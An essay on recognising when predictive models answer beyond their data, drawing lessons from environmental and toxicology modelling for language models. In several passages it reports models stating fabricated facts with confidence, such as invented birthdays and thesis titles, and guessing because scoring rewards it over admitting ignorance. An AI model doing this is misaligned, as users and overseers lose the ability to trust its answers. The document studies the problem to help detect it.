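# Judging when a language model answers beyond its data: what environmental, climate and water modelling can teach

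## What it means for a model to answer beyond its data

A model extrapolates when it gives a prediction for a case unlike those in its training or calibration data. A forecast of river flow in a drier climate than any on record is an extrapolation, and so is a chatbot's answer about a person who hardly appears in its training text. Either may still be right. A model's support is the range of cases that its training data cover well enough to back an answer, and extrapolation begins where that range ends. Hydrologists, ecologists and toxicologists have spent decades working out how to tell when a prediction falls outside a model's support. Users of language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar systems, have the same problem and usually know much less about the data.

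### Four scientific models

A rainfall-runoff model estimates river flow from the rain that falls on a catchment (the land that drains into the river). Many planners use conceptual models, which represent the ideas behind the physical processes without solving the physical equations (Fowler, Peel and colleagues, 2016, *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions*). Such a model works like a few leaky tanks that fill with rain, with a parameter for how fast each one drains. Hydrologists calibrate the model by adjusting these parameters until the simulated flow matches what a gauge recorded in past years. Then they run it for a future with less rain, or for a river that has no gauge. In *RAT* (short for robustness assessment test), Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021) explain that using a model for a changed climate assumes that it can reproduce how the catchment responds to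 conditions rarely or never seen, and that its parameters are not peculiar to the weather of the calibration years.

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells and uses the equations of physics to calculate how motion, heat and moisture change over time. Modellers represent processes smaller than a cell, most importantly clouds, with approximate formulas whose constants they tune against observations. The main use of such a model is to predict how the climate would respond to carbon dioxide levels that have not occurred since weather measurements began. The laws of physics still hold at those levels, which is a reason to trust the model more than a fitted curve, but the tuned formulas may not.

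To map where a species lives, an ecologist usually starts with a list of places where it has been found and layers of data such as temperature and rainfall. A statistical model learns which combinations of conditions go with the species' presence and fills in the rest of the map, including regions nobody has surveyed. Whether the model is answering beyond its data depends on distance in predictor space, the space whose axes are the model's input variables. Its predictions for a valley a thousand kilometres away may be well supported if the temperature and rainfall there are familiar, while its predictions for a nearby mountaintop may not be. Still, a model that extrapolates geographically is more likely to extrapolate in predictor space as well, as Mahoney (2023) notes in *waywiser*, a paper on software for checking spatial models.

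Quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs) are models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure and properties. Modellers fit them to compounds that laboratories have tested, and regulators and companies then use them to predict the toxicity of untested compounds. A model fitted to one family of solvents will still return a number for a pesticide that poisons by a different mechanism, but that number may not be useful.

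### How a language model arrives at an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build language models in stages. In pre-training, they feed a network a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections when its predictions are wrong. Post-training then teaches this base model to answer questions and do tasks. Developers train it on example answers, reward outputs that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, reward outputs that are correct. They then build the model into a product, which may add web search. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer.

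Support for an answer can thus come from the training text or from documents and search results in the model's input. The training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, so only documents and search results can support answers about later events.

To write an answer, the network computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. This procedure is the same whether the training text contained the relevant fact a thousand times or never. The model learns grammar, tone and the usual form of a date or thesis title from the training text as a whole, but a particular fact may appear in only one passage or in none, so an answer with no support in the text can read as well as any other.

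Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all plausible and all wrong. Fluent statements like these, which neither the training data nor the supplied documents support, are usually called hallucinations.

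Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero, so developers who tune a model for high scores end up with one that guesses.

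Readers have trouble telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They scored these judgements by AUROC, here the chance that a reader puts more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models computed for the same answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about correctness that readers did not get from the explanations. In a further experiment, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right from wrong. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all old by now. Most of the readers had no expertise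 in the subjects, and experts would do better, mainly because they would already know the answers.

### Whether it is extrapolation, and whether it is wrong

Steyvers and colleagues measured whether readers could spot wrong answers. They did not measure whether readers could spot unsupported answers, which are easy to confuse with wrong ones. A modeller can tell whether a case lies beyond the data by comparing the two before anyone knows the outcome, but whether the answer is wrong depends on the outcome itself. Answers can be right or wrong both within the data and beyond it.

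| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | River: a model simulates a year with rainfall close to the calibration average, and the gauge agrees. Language model: GPT-3.5 answers, on a textbook physics question, that two carts which collide and stick together have the same velocity. | River: in a South Korean catchment a model does well on the record as a whole, yet no parameter set tried is acceptable in all 15 categories of climatic conditions. Language model: DeepSeek-V3 counts two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. |
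| Unsupported | River: in 61 Australian catchments, models still give acceptable flows when rainfall is up to 15% below or 20% above that of the calibration years. Language model: a model whose training text lacks a person's birthday produces a date and happens to hit it. | River: across 216 catchments, models calibrated in a wetter climate overestimate the average flow in a drier one. Language model: DeepSeek-V3 produces three birthdays for Adam Kalai, all wrong. |

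The South Korean, Australian and 216-catchment results come from earlier studies that Fowler and colleagues review. The ordinary year and the lucky birthday are invented examples. The other language-model cases come from Steyvers and colleagues and from Kalai and colleagues.

Some of these placements are debatable. The Australian case is a mild extrapolation at most, because a period with 15% less rain still contains plenty of days like those in the calibration record. The three different birthdays make it likely that the true date was missing from the training text, but nobody outside DeepSeek can check. The miscounted letters are classed as a supported case only because the question contained everything needed to answer it.

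Watching for unfamiliar questions will not catch the errors in the top right cell, because the questions there are familiar. Popular misconceptions belong in this cell too, since a model that repeats a false claim found on thousands of web pages has plenty of data behind it. Two common definitions of hallucination disagree about such cases. Some researchers mean a plausible falsehood, and others mean a statement with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Kalai and colleagues can treat these as equivalent for their purposes because their proofs assume training text free of errors, in which no falsehood could have any grounding. Real training text contains errors, so a repeated misconception is a hallucination by the first definition but not the second. The reverse is true of a birthday that the model guesses correctly without any data.

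Extrapolation still carries risk, because errors are more common where training data is sparse. *PhantomBench* (2026), a set of tests built on concepts that do not exist, cites several earlier studies for what it calls a well-established finding, that models are more likely to fabricate things about concepts that are rarer in the pre-training data. But sparse data does not show that a particular answer is wrong, and machine-learning researchers study the two problems in separate fields. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data, and failure prediction looks for outputs likely to be wrong. According to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), the usual metrics still treat these largely in isolation, although a system in use faces both problems at once.

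There is also confusion within the first field about what detectors test. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors test whether an input produces unusual activity inside the network or an unconfident prediction, rather than whether it comes from outside the training distribution. A new input may produce neither. A warning score's good record on one of these questions is therefore not evidence that it will do well on the others.

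### Where the practices came from

The oldest of the scientific practices is to hold back some data for testing. Nicolle and colleagues note that statisticians were doing this by 1931. In hydrology, the standard form of the practice comes from Vít Klemeš's *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (1986), which sets out a series of tests that get harder as the model's task becomes more demanding. Klemeš claimed no originality, and he cautioned that passing every test was necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate.

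Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, if verifying it means establishing its truth. Such proof is possible only in a closed system, where all the components are known to be correct, as in symbolic logic. A groundwater model is never closed. It requires values for how easily water passes through the rock everywhere in the region, but drillers have sampled only a few spots. The samples are much smaller than the model's grid cells, and the relation between the two scales is uncertain. Even the measurements depend on assumptions built into the instruments.

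If such a model disagrees with observation, something is wrong with it, though it may be hard to find out what. Oreskes and colleagues argue that a modeller can conclude less from agreement, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel each other. Concluding from a match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who promises to stay in if it rains may also stay in when it is sunny, so finding them at home does not establish that it is raining. A match does confirm the model to some degree, and the confirmation grows with the number and variety of observations that agree.

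Hydrologists sometimes check a forecast years later against what happened, which they call a post-audit. Oreskes and colleagues support their argument with a review of five post-audits. None of the five models had predicted the future accurately, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a later change. Five cases are too few to estimate how often models fail in general, but the post-audits they cite show that a model can match the past well and then fail badly.

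Their complaint about split data still applies. Modellers would tune a model on the first part of a record, compare it with the second part, find a poor match, tune it again and then call it verified. By then they had used the second part for calibration too. Similarly, language-model developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet the specification, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A test used to guide training in this way is weak evidence of how a model will answer new kinds of questions.

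Not everyone accepted the conclusion. Rykiel (1996) surveyed the dispute for ecologists and found that some authors thought validation essential, some thought it impossible, and some thought models could only be invalidated. Much of the disagreement is over the word "validation", which some hydrologists have dropped; Fowler and colleagues write of an "evaluation period" instead. The logical point holds whichever term they use. Oreskes and colleagues remarked in passing that it no doubt held for many artificial intelligence models too, and that seems right for most factual questions. But arithmetic and formal proofs belong to the closed systems that the argument exempts, so a checker can verify an individual calculation or proof outright, even if we know little about the model that produced it.

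Toxicologists approached the problem through regulation. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose work includes chemical safety, agreed the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*, which revised the earlier Setubal principles. Under these principles, a model should have, among other things, a defined applicability domain, the declared set of cases for which its stated accuracy should hold. Mahoney describes a later version of this idea for spatial models, which Meyer and Pebesma published in 2021. It uses a dissimilarity index to measure how much a new place differs from the most similar training case.

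### What would have to carry over

That move was easy in one respect. Toxicity models and species maps both take a fixed list of inputs, and their builders normally have all the training cases, so they can calculate how far a new case is from the data. Hydrologists can also eventually check their forecasts against gauge readings.

Extrapolation is harder to identify in language models because the input can be any text, and there is no agreed axis, comparable to rainfall, for measuring how far one question is from another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 experimental systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. The problems were new, but older ones with worked solutions are widely available online. Whether this was extrapolation depends on whether one compares the problems or the methods used to solve them,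 and there is no agreed way to settle that choice. Outsiders also usually cannot inspect the training text, since the public knows little about how companies develop most of the leading models.

Transfer therefore depends on whether some substitute for the missing information works well enough. Theory can establish what a detector could recognise even in principle. Researchers can also measure distances between a network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text it is processing, and see whether errors grow with distance. Where they control the training data, they can deliberately test a model outside it and examine the model's internal workings. Events after the knowledge cutoff can serve as withheld test data. These approaches mostly address extrapolation. Others look more directly for error, by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, or by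 checking an answer against a document or a calculation. Comparing answers would have flagged the three birthdays, but it would have helped less with the letters in "DEEPSEEK", where ten trials gave only twos and threes. Finally, researchers can use the record of models in use to check whether the limits that developers declare, and the questions that models decline, match where the errors occur.

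## What theory says about recognising extrapolation

Distance from the training data predicts error well if the quantity being predicted changes gradually from one case to the next, as rainfall mostly does but birthdays don't. For language models, this difference matters more than any improvement in how the distance is measured.

### When distance predicts error

Geostatisticians use kriging to estimate rainfall, ore grades or groundwater levels between the points where someone has measured them. Machine-learning researchers know the same method as Gaussian process regression. The modeller assumes that values at two places are correlated and that the correlation falls as the places get further apart. Each prediction then comes with a standard error. In the simplest case, with one rain gauge and a known regional average, it is

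s × √(1 − r²)

where s is the standard deviation of rainfall across the region and r is the correlation between the gauge and the new place. Say s is 100 mm a year. At a village close to the gauge, where r is 0.9, the standard error is 44 mm. Further out, where r is 0.5, it is 87 mm. Very far away r is zero, and the standard error levels off at 100 mm.

The standard error depends only on where the gauge is and on the correlation the modeller assumes, not on the gauge's reading. If a mountain range separates the village from the gauge, the true correlation may be well below 0.9, which would make the stated uncertainty too small. The ceiling of 100 mm has a similar weakness. It reflects how much rainfall has varied so far, and a different climate could produce larger errors.

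A cruder version of the argument does not use probabilities. If rainfall never changes by more than 2 mm per kilometre, then copying the reading from a gauge 10 km away gives an error of at most 20 mm. Without a limit on how fast the quantity changes, the error could be any size, however short the distance. The dissimilarity index for spatial models relies on the assumption that such a limit exists, as do similar measures for chemicals. For chemicals the assumption sometimes fails, because one extra chemical group can make a molecule much more toxic.

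The assumption that similar questions have similar answers fails more often for questions in ordinary language. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the largest city in Australia?" share most of their words but have different answers. For some facts, the correlation is zero at every distance. If one villager's birthday is missing from the training text, a model cannot infer it from everyone else's, so the standard error is at its maximum even for questions very close to the data.

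### Convex hulls and high dimension

Modellers who want a yes-or-no rule often check whether each input lies within the range of the training data. This is reasonable for a river model with four inputs. Suppose a new case comes from the same source as the training data, and each input independently has a 99% chance of falling within its known range. All four will be in range 96% of the time. With 100 inputs, the chance that all are in range is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.004%. Nearly every case then has at least one input out of range, although the source has not changed. Real inputs are usually correlated, which makes the drop less steep.

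The convex hull is a tighter boundary. A case lies inside the hull if it equals a weighted average of the training cases, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. For a single input, the hull is the range from the smallest value to the largest. For two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Many machine-learning researchers define interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it.

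Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that by this definition modern models extrapolate nearly all the time. They start from a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion, and the number roughly doubles with every two extra dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outer 5% of the radius holds more than 99% of the volume.

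Balestriero and colleagues then checked real pictures. A standard image-recognition network turns each picture into 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted the test pictures that fell inside the hull of the training pictures.

| Pictures | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
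| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

ImageNet had a million training pictures, yet 99% of the test pictures fell outside the hull when each picture was described by only 30 numbers. Networks trained on such pictures still classify new ones very well, so Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of error. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the check is useless when there are fewer training cases than inputs, because the hull is then flat and a new case almost never lies exactly on it.

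Whether a case is inside the hull also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the training points lie on a circle, any new point on the circle is outside their hull, because the hull's edges cut across the interior. But if each point is described by its angle, the new point lies between two old ones. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) makes a similar change of coordinates. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, to describe the activity in a network's last hidden layer with a small set of coordinates. In these coordinates most test cases were inside the hull, and better models needed fewer coordinates. Yet the paper also reports that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether networks interpolate, but both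 conclude that the hull is a bad way to predict how well networks perform.

The hull can also mislead when a point is inside it but far from the data. If an ecologist has records of a species only from hot, dry sites and cold, wet ones, a mild site with moderate rainfall is in the middle of the hull but far from every record.

### The claim that language models only interpolate

In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) still use the hull to argue for a general limit on language models. They reason that a model trained to predict text has only the correlations in a fixed body of text and can only recombine them. They hold that a model cannot reliably do a task if the answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data, if the task requires causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not contain, or if it depends on information from after the knowledge cutoff.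 They expect performance to decline gently as a task approaches this boundary and collapse beyond it, and they argue that a larger model or a better prompt would not help.

The condition about the knowledge cutoff is right for a model without search or documents, except for things it can work out in advance, such as the date of an eclipse. The other two conditions are controversial.

To test them, Kimuya and colleagues chose an unusual circuit, a short circuit with three diodes that limit the voltage. They asked a GPT-5.2 model to write a program that generates realistic measurements, and compared its output with measurements from a real circuit. One prompt gave only basic details, such as the supply voltage, the current and the type of sensor, and another added the full experimental procedure. With a 2.5 V supply, the real circuit settled at 0.91 V and 8.5 A. The program from the basic prompt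 produced 2.5 V and 50 A. The program from the detailed prompt produced 0.05 V and 4.9 A, with far more extreme current readings than a real sensor would give.

The second result is a real failure because the model had the components and the measurement steps in its input. The first is weaker evidence because the basic prompt never mentions diodes, so the model simulated the ordinary short circuit that the prompt described. The paper also describes the real power as three orders of magnitude lower than the simulated power, but the figures it reports, 7.7 and 125 watts, differ only by a factor of 16.

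Kimuya and colleagues rely most on a check of Ohm's law, in which they subtracted voltage divided by current from the recorded resistance. The difference was typically about 0.006 ohms in the real data and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the simulated data. They take the tiny figure as proof that the model did not treat voltage and current as separate, noisy measurements, but the program calculated resistance by dividing voltage by current, so the difference had to be zero apart from rounding, however noisy the two were. The paper's appendix describes code that adds independent noise to each.

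They also fitted a diode equation to all the data, and the simulated measurements violated it badly. However, the equation predicted the real voltages slightly worse than their average would have (R² was −0.06 and −0.03 at the two supply voltages), so it is a poor standard for judging the simulated measurements.

The experiment also did not produce the contrast that the theory predicts. Kimuya and colleagues place voltages below 0.3 V, where Ohm's law is enough, inside the horizon, so a model should do reasonably well there. The program generated from the detailed prompt stayed entirely in that range and still got the physics wrong, with voltage falling as current rose. Because the model failed on both sides of the proposed boundary, its failures are not evidence that the boundary exists. Testing one model on one circuit also could not establish a limit for all language models. Kimuya and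 colleagues again got bad data when they had the model write out the numbers directly, without a program, but this test used the same circuit and changed only the output format.

They never computed the hull either. They had no access to the training text, and it is unclear how they could have computed a hull from it. The average of two sentences is not a sentence, so texts have no hull until someone converts them into numbers, and the circle example shows that whether a new point falls inside the hull can depend on the conversion. Language models typically represent each word or piece of a word by 512 numbers or more. If the data fill that many dimensions, nearly every new text is outside the hull, including routine questions that models answer correctly. If a few well-chosen numbers describe each text instead, nearly every new text may be inside. AI systems have also proved mathematical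 statements that had been open for decades. A defender of the hull argument must either count those proofs as interpolation, in which case the limit rules out little of interest, or accept that models can work outside the hull.

### Facts that other facts do not predict

For birthdays and similar facts, counting mentions is more useful than measuring distance. Suppose a training set contains ten statements about birthdays: six about Ada, two about Ben, and one each about Carl and Dina. If we remove one statement at random, there is a two in ten chance that none of the other nine is about the same person. This suggests that the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about somebody new. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next item is new as the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once.

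Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala turned this into a lower bound on errors in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai and colleagues later extended it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. Suppose that a model states birthdays about as often as its training text does. When the person is new to it, the model can only guess among 365 dates, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its overall error rate should then be close to the share of once-seen statements. The theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

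error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements, s is the share of them that are the only statement about their question, m is the number of wrong answers per question (364 for birthdays), and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

If s is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 7.7% with a million training statements and at least 18% with 100 million. With only 10,000, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem gives no information. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most s plus a term that shrinks as N grows, so the limit is close to the best possible. They say informally that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Strictly, s is a share of statements, not people, so in the example above s is 20% even though half the people appear once.

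The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that each question has one right answer, which is random and independent of the other answers. Birthdays fit these assumptions fairly well. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher where the text contains mistakes or states facts in several ways.

A more important assumption for detection is that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training statements, so these errors arise without any shift in the questions. A question about an unknown person looks just like one about a known person, so a detector that searches for unusual questions has no basis for flagging it. Unusual questions are a separate source of error, and Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

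The last term, δ, limits the theorem to models that are roughly calibrated. It is the difference between how much probability the model gives to its more confident answers and how often such answers occur in the training text. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave these answers too much probability overall, scaling them all down would improve its predictions of the text, so training that has converged will already have removed the excess. Post-training does not push δ towards zero in this way. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and set to say "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate but would be badly calibrated in this sense. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

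The count does not explain every error. Book and article titles usually appear in many places, so few of them should be once-seen facts, yet models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that the network stores such titles poorly. A high count therefore does not guarantee a right answer, and an answer with a count of zero can still be right if it follows from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) repeats the 2023 paper's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model must learn from observations, and systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules. A model can multiply two numbers that never appeared together in its training text, and the theorem does not apply to such answers.

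Another weakness of the 2023 version, according to *Innovation* (2026), is that its bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of possible statements it leaves out. The later theorem doesn't have the term that causes this, and its allowance for sample size shrinks as the training set grows.

### Why models guess when they could abstain

Post-training could still teach a model to abstain on facts that appeared only once in its training data, but the usual tests reward guessing. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

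They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. The question gives a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns zero. When t is 0.9, the penalty is nine points. A model with a 95% chance of being right would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering, so it should answer. At 80% it would average −1 point, so it should abstain.

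Kalai and colleagues tried this in 2026 with 4,326 short factual questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. The safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's plain accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when errors carried a one-point penalty. The other three models showed the same reversal. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, worse than a model that abstained on every question.

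The experiment supports the claim that a developer who selects for accuracy will tend to reject a useful safeguard. It does not show how much of the guessing in current models comes from selecting for accuracy.

### Learning to recognise errors from examples

A separate detector might do better, but it can only use differences that it can measure. Suppose half of the unfamiliar questions look exactly like familiar ones in everything the detector measures, and the detector identifies the other half perfectly. Its AUROC is then 0.75, the average of 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second. Raising this figure requires a new kind of measurement rather than more training examples.

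A detector that learns only from correct examples may also be unable to tell when a rule is too broad. Suppose it sees the numbers 4, 8, 16 and 64, all labelled valid. The rule could be "even numbers" or "powers of two from 2 upwards", so the detector can't tell whether 6 is valid. If the rule is the second one, more valid examples won't help, because they will all be even. A single error labelled as such, "6 is invalid", would rule out "even numbers".

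Generating valid numbers is easy here, since a program that outputs only powers of two satisfies both rules. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced a model of this kind of problem, called language generation in the limit, in which an algorithm sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. For any countable collection of candidate languages, some algorithm succeeds after finitely many errors. Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, proves that for some larger collections, an algorithm can succeed only if it is allowed to keep making errors forever, though these can become so rare that their rate is zero. These results concern generation and do not give a method for recognising the errors.

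At first sight the number example contradicts Kalai and colleagues, who prove that for a calibrated model generating valid answers is at least as hard as classifying them. They use the model itself as a classifier, which accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They test this classifier on an even mix of valid answers and random errors, and show that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − small terms

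The two results differ in how much the generator must cover. A calibrated model must spread its answers over everything in the training text, whereas the program in the example can keep to powers of two. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

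The inequality also implies that a calibrated model that makes errors 10% of the time when generating misclassifies at most about 5% of the answers in this test, which is mildly encouraging. But the wrong answers in the test are random, such as arbitrary false dates. Users need to catch the errors the model actually makes, and the classifier will accept any of those that the model gives a high probability.

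A good detector needs labelled examples of the kinds of error it will have to detect in use. Hydrologists get these by comparing predictions with later gauge readings, but for a language model, somebody usually has to check the answers.

### Guarantees from past cases

Conformal prediction can turn such checked cases into a guarantee. Suppose a hydrologist has 99 past forecasts from days that weren't used to calibrate the model, and the 90th smallest error is 12 cubic metres per second. The hydrologist then gives the next forecast as a range of plus or minus 12. If the new day is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 days are equally probable, then its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so within the range. This holds even if the model is bad, but the range will be wider.

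The same procedure works when a language model answers multiple-choice questions. A developer takes 99 questions with known answers and records a score for the model's uncertainty about each right answer. For a new question, they keep every option whose uncertainty score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99. The resulting list will include the right answer 90% of the time, and if it contains several options, the system can abstain.

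That 90% is an average over all questions, so a method can achieve it while failing on some topics. Suppose 90% of questions are about well-covered topics and 10% about obscure ones. A method whose list always includes the right answer for the first group and never for the second satisfies the guarantee. If a new group of users asks about obscure topics half of the time, the list will include the right answer for only 50% of their questions.

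A drier climate breaks exchangeability in the same way. Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving past cases different weights. If dry years make up 10% of the record but will make up 50% of the future, each dry year should get five times its original weight, and each wet year a little over half. This works only if errors in dry years behave as they did before. The record must also contain some dry years, because the method can't correct for conditions with no past cases to reweight.

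Conformal prediction should therefore transfer well to a language model that handles a steady stream of similar questions, such as one on a company's help desk, as long as staff keep checking a random sample of the answers. It is much less useful for questions unlike any that past users asked. The calculation gives the same 90% whether or not the new questions resemble the old ones, so the developer has to check whether they do in some other way.

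## Studies that measure distance from the training data

Ecologists check for unfamiliar cases by measuring how far each case is from the training data. Many of them make maps with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees. It gives a prediction for every cell on the map, including cells with a climate that nobody has sampled, and those predictions look like all the others. In *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020; journal version 2021) proposed the dissimilarity index to find such cells, along with a rule for how high the index can go before the model's stated accuracy stops applying.

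### The dissimilarity index, step by step

The inputs come in different units, such as degrees and millimetres, so the modeller first rescales them. They subtract the input's average over the training cases from each value, then divide by the standard deviation. A difference of 1 then means one standard deviation for every input.

Next they multiply each input by a weight for its importance in the model. To find the weight, they shuffle that input's values among the cases and record how much the model's squared error rises. Suppose a new site differs from a sampled one by 2 standard deviations in rainfall and 1 in temperature. If the weights are 3 for rainfall and 1 for temperature, the weighted differences are 6 and 1, and the distance between the sites is √(6² + 1²), or about 6.1. For a model with the weights swapped, the weighted differences are 2 and 3, and the distance is only about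 3.6, because that model relies mostly on temperature, in which the sites differ less.

The modeller then measures the distance from the new site to every training case and keeps the smallest. The index is

DI = distance to the nearest training case ÷ average distance between training cases

In Meyer and Pebesma's example, the new case is 2.46 from its nearest training case and the training cases are on average 2.29 from each other, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. An index of zero means the new case matches a training case in every input that affects the model's predictions. An index above 1 means the new case is further from its nearest training case than training cases are from each other on average.

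Whether 1.07 is too high depends on how the modeller tested the model. In cross-validation, the modeller divides the training cases into groups, often ten, fits the model to all but one group, predicts the cases in that group, and repeats until every group has been predicted. The resulting error describes the model's accuracy on cases about as unfamiliar as the held-out ones. Meyer and Pebesma therefore also calculate the index for each training case, using its nearest neighbour from a different group, and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the training cases do not exceed. In one of their simulated maps the threshold was 0.59. By that standard a case with an index of 1.07 would be far outside the data, although the two figures come from different examples. The map cells with an index no higher than the threshold make up the area of applicability, the mapping equivalent of an applicability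 domain.

To test the rule, Meyer and Pebesma needed to know the true value everywhere, so they invented a variable that depends on six real climate measurements across Europe. They varied the formula and the sampled sites to get 972 prediction tasks. With the 95% threshold, the true error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. One map, made from 50 sampled sites, showed predictions of a variable that runs from 0 to 1. Its cross-validation error was 0.08, and its true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error, or 0.62 without the importance weights. Disagreement among the forest's 500 trees, a common measure of uncertainty, had a different spatial pattern from the true errors.

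The threshold is only as reliable as the cross-validation used to set it. When Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 samples in 50 tight clusters, cross-validation with random groups gave an error of 0.021, because nearly every held-out sample had close neighbours from its own cluster in the training data. Holding out whole clusters gave 0.039. Each method also produced its own area, within which its estimate was close to the true error: 0.024 in the smaller area from random groups and 0.043 in the larger area from whole clusters. A modeller can therefore report the lower error for the smaller area or the higher error for the larger one, but it would be wrong to report the lower error for the larger area. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, describe software that chooses the groups so that the held-out samples are about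 as far from the training samples as the map cells are.

Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that these simulations favour the method. Their invented variable depends entirely on the inputs, so most of the error comes from gaps in coverage. In a real map, much of the error may come from noise or an unmeasured cause, and distance captures neither. They also point out that a high index means the error is unknown, not necessarily large. The measure also depends on how the modeller expresses the inputs. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm makes no difference to a random forest, because its trees use only the order of the values, but it changes the distances and therefore the area of applicability.

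### Ranges, densities and counts

Species mappers also use a simpler check, the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS). It scores how far each input is inside or outside the range of the training data and keeps the lowest score, so a negative result means that at least one input is out of range. An ecologist can then see which input is responsible. However, MESS does not detect new combinations of values that are each within range. For example, if the training samples come from hot, dry deserts and cold, wet bogs, a hot, wet swamp passes the check even though no sample was both hot and wet.

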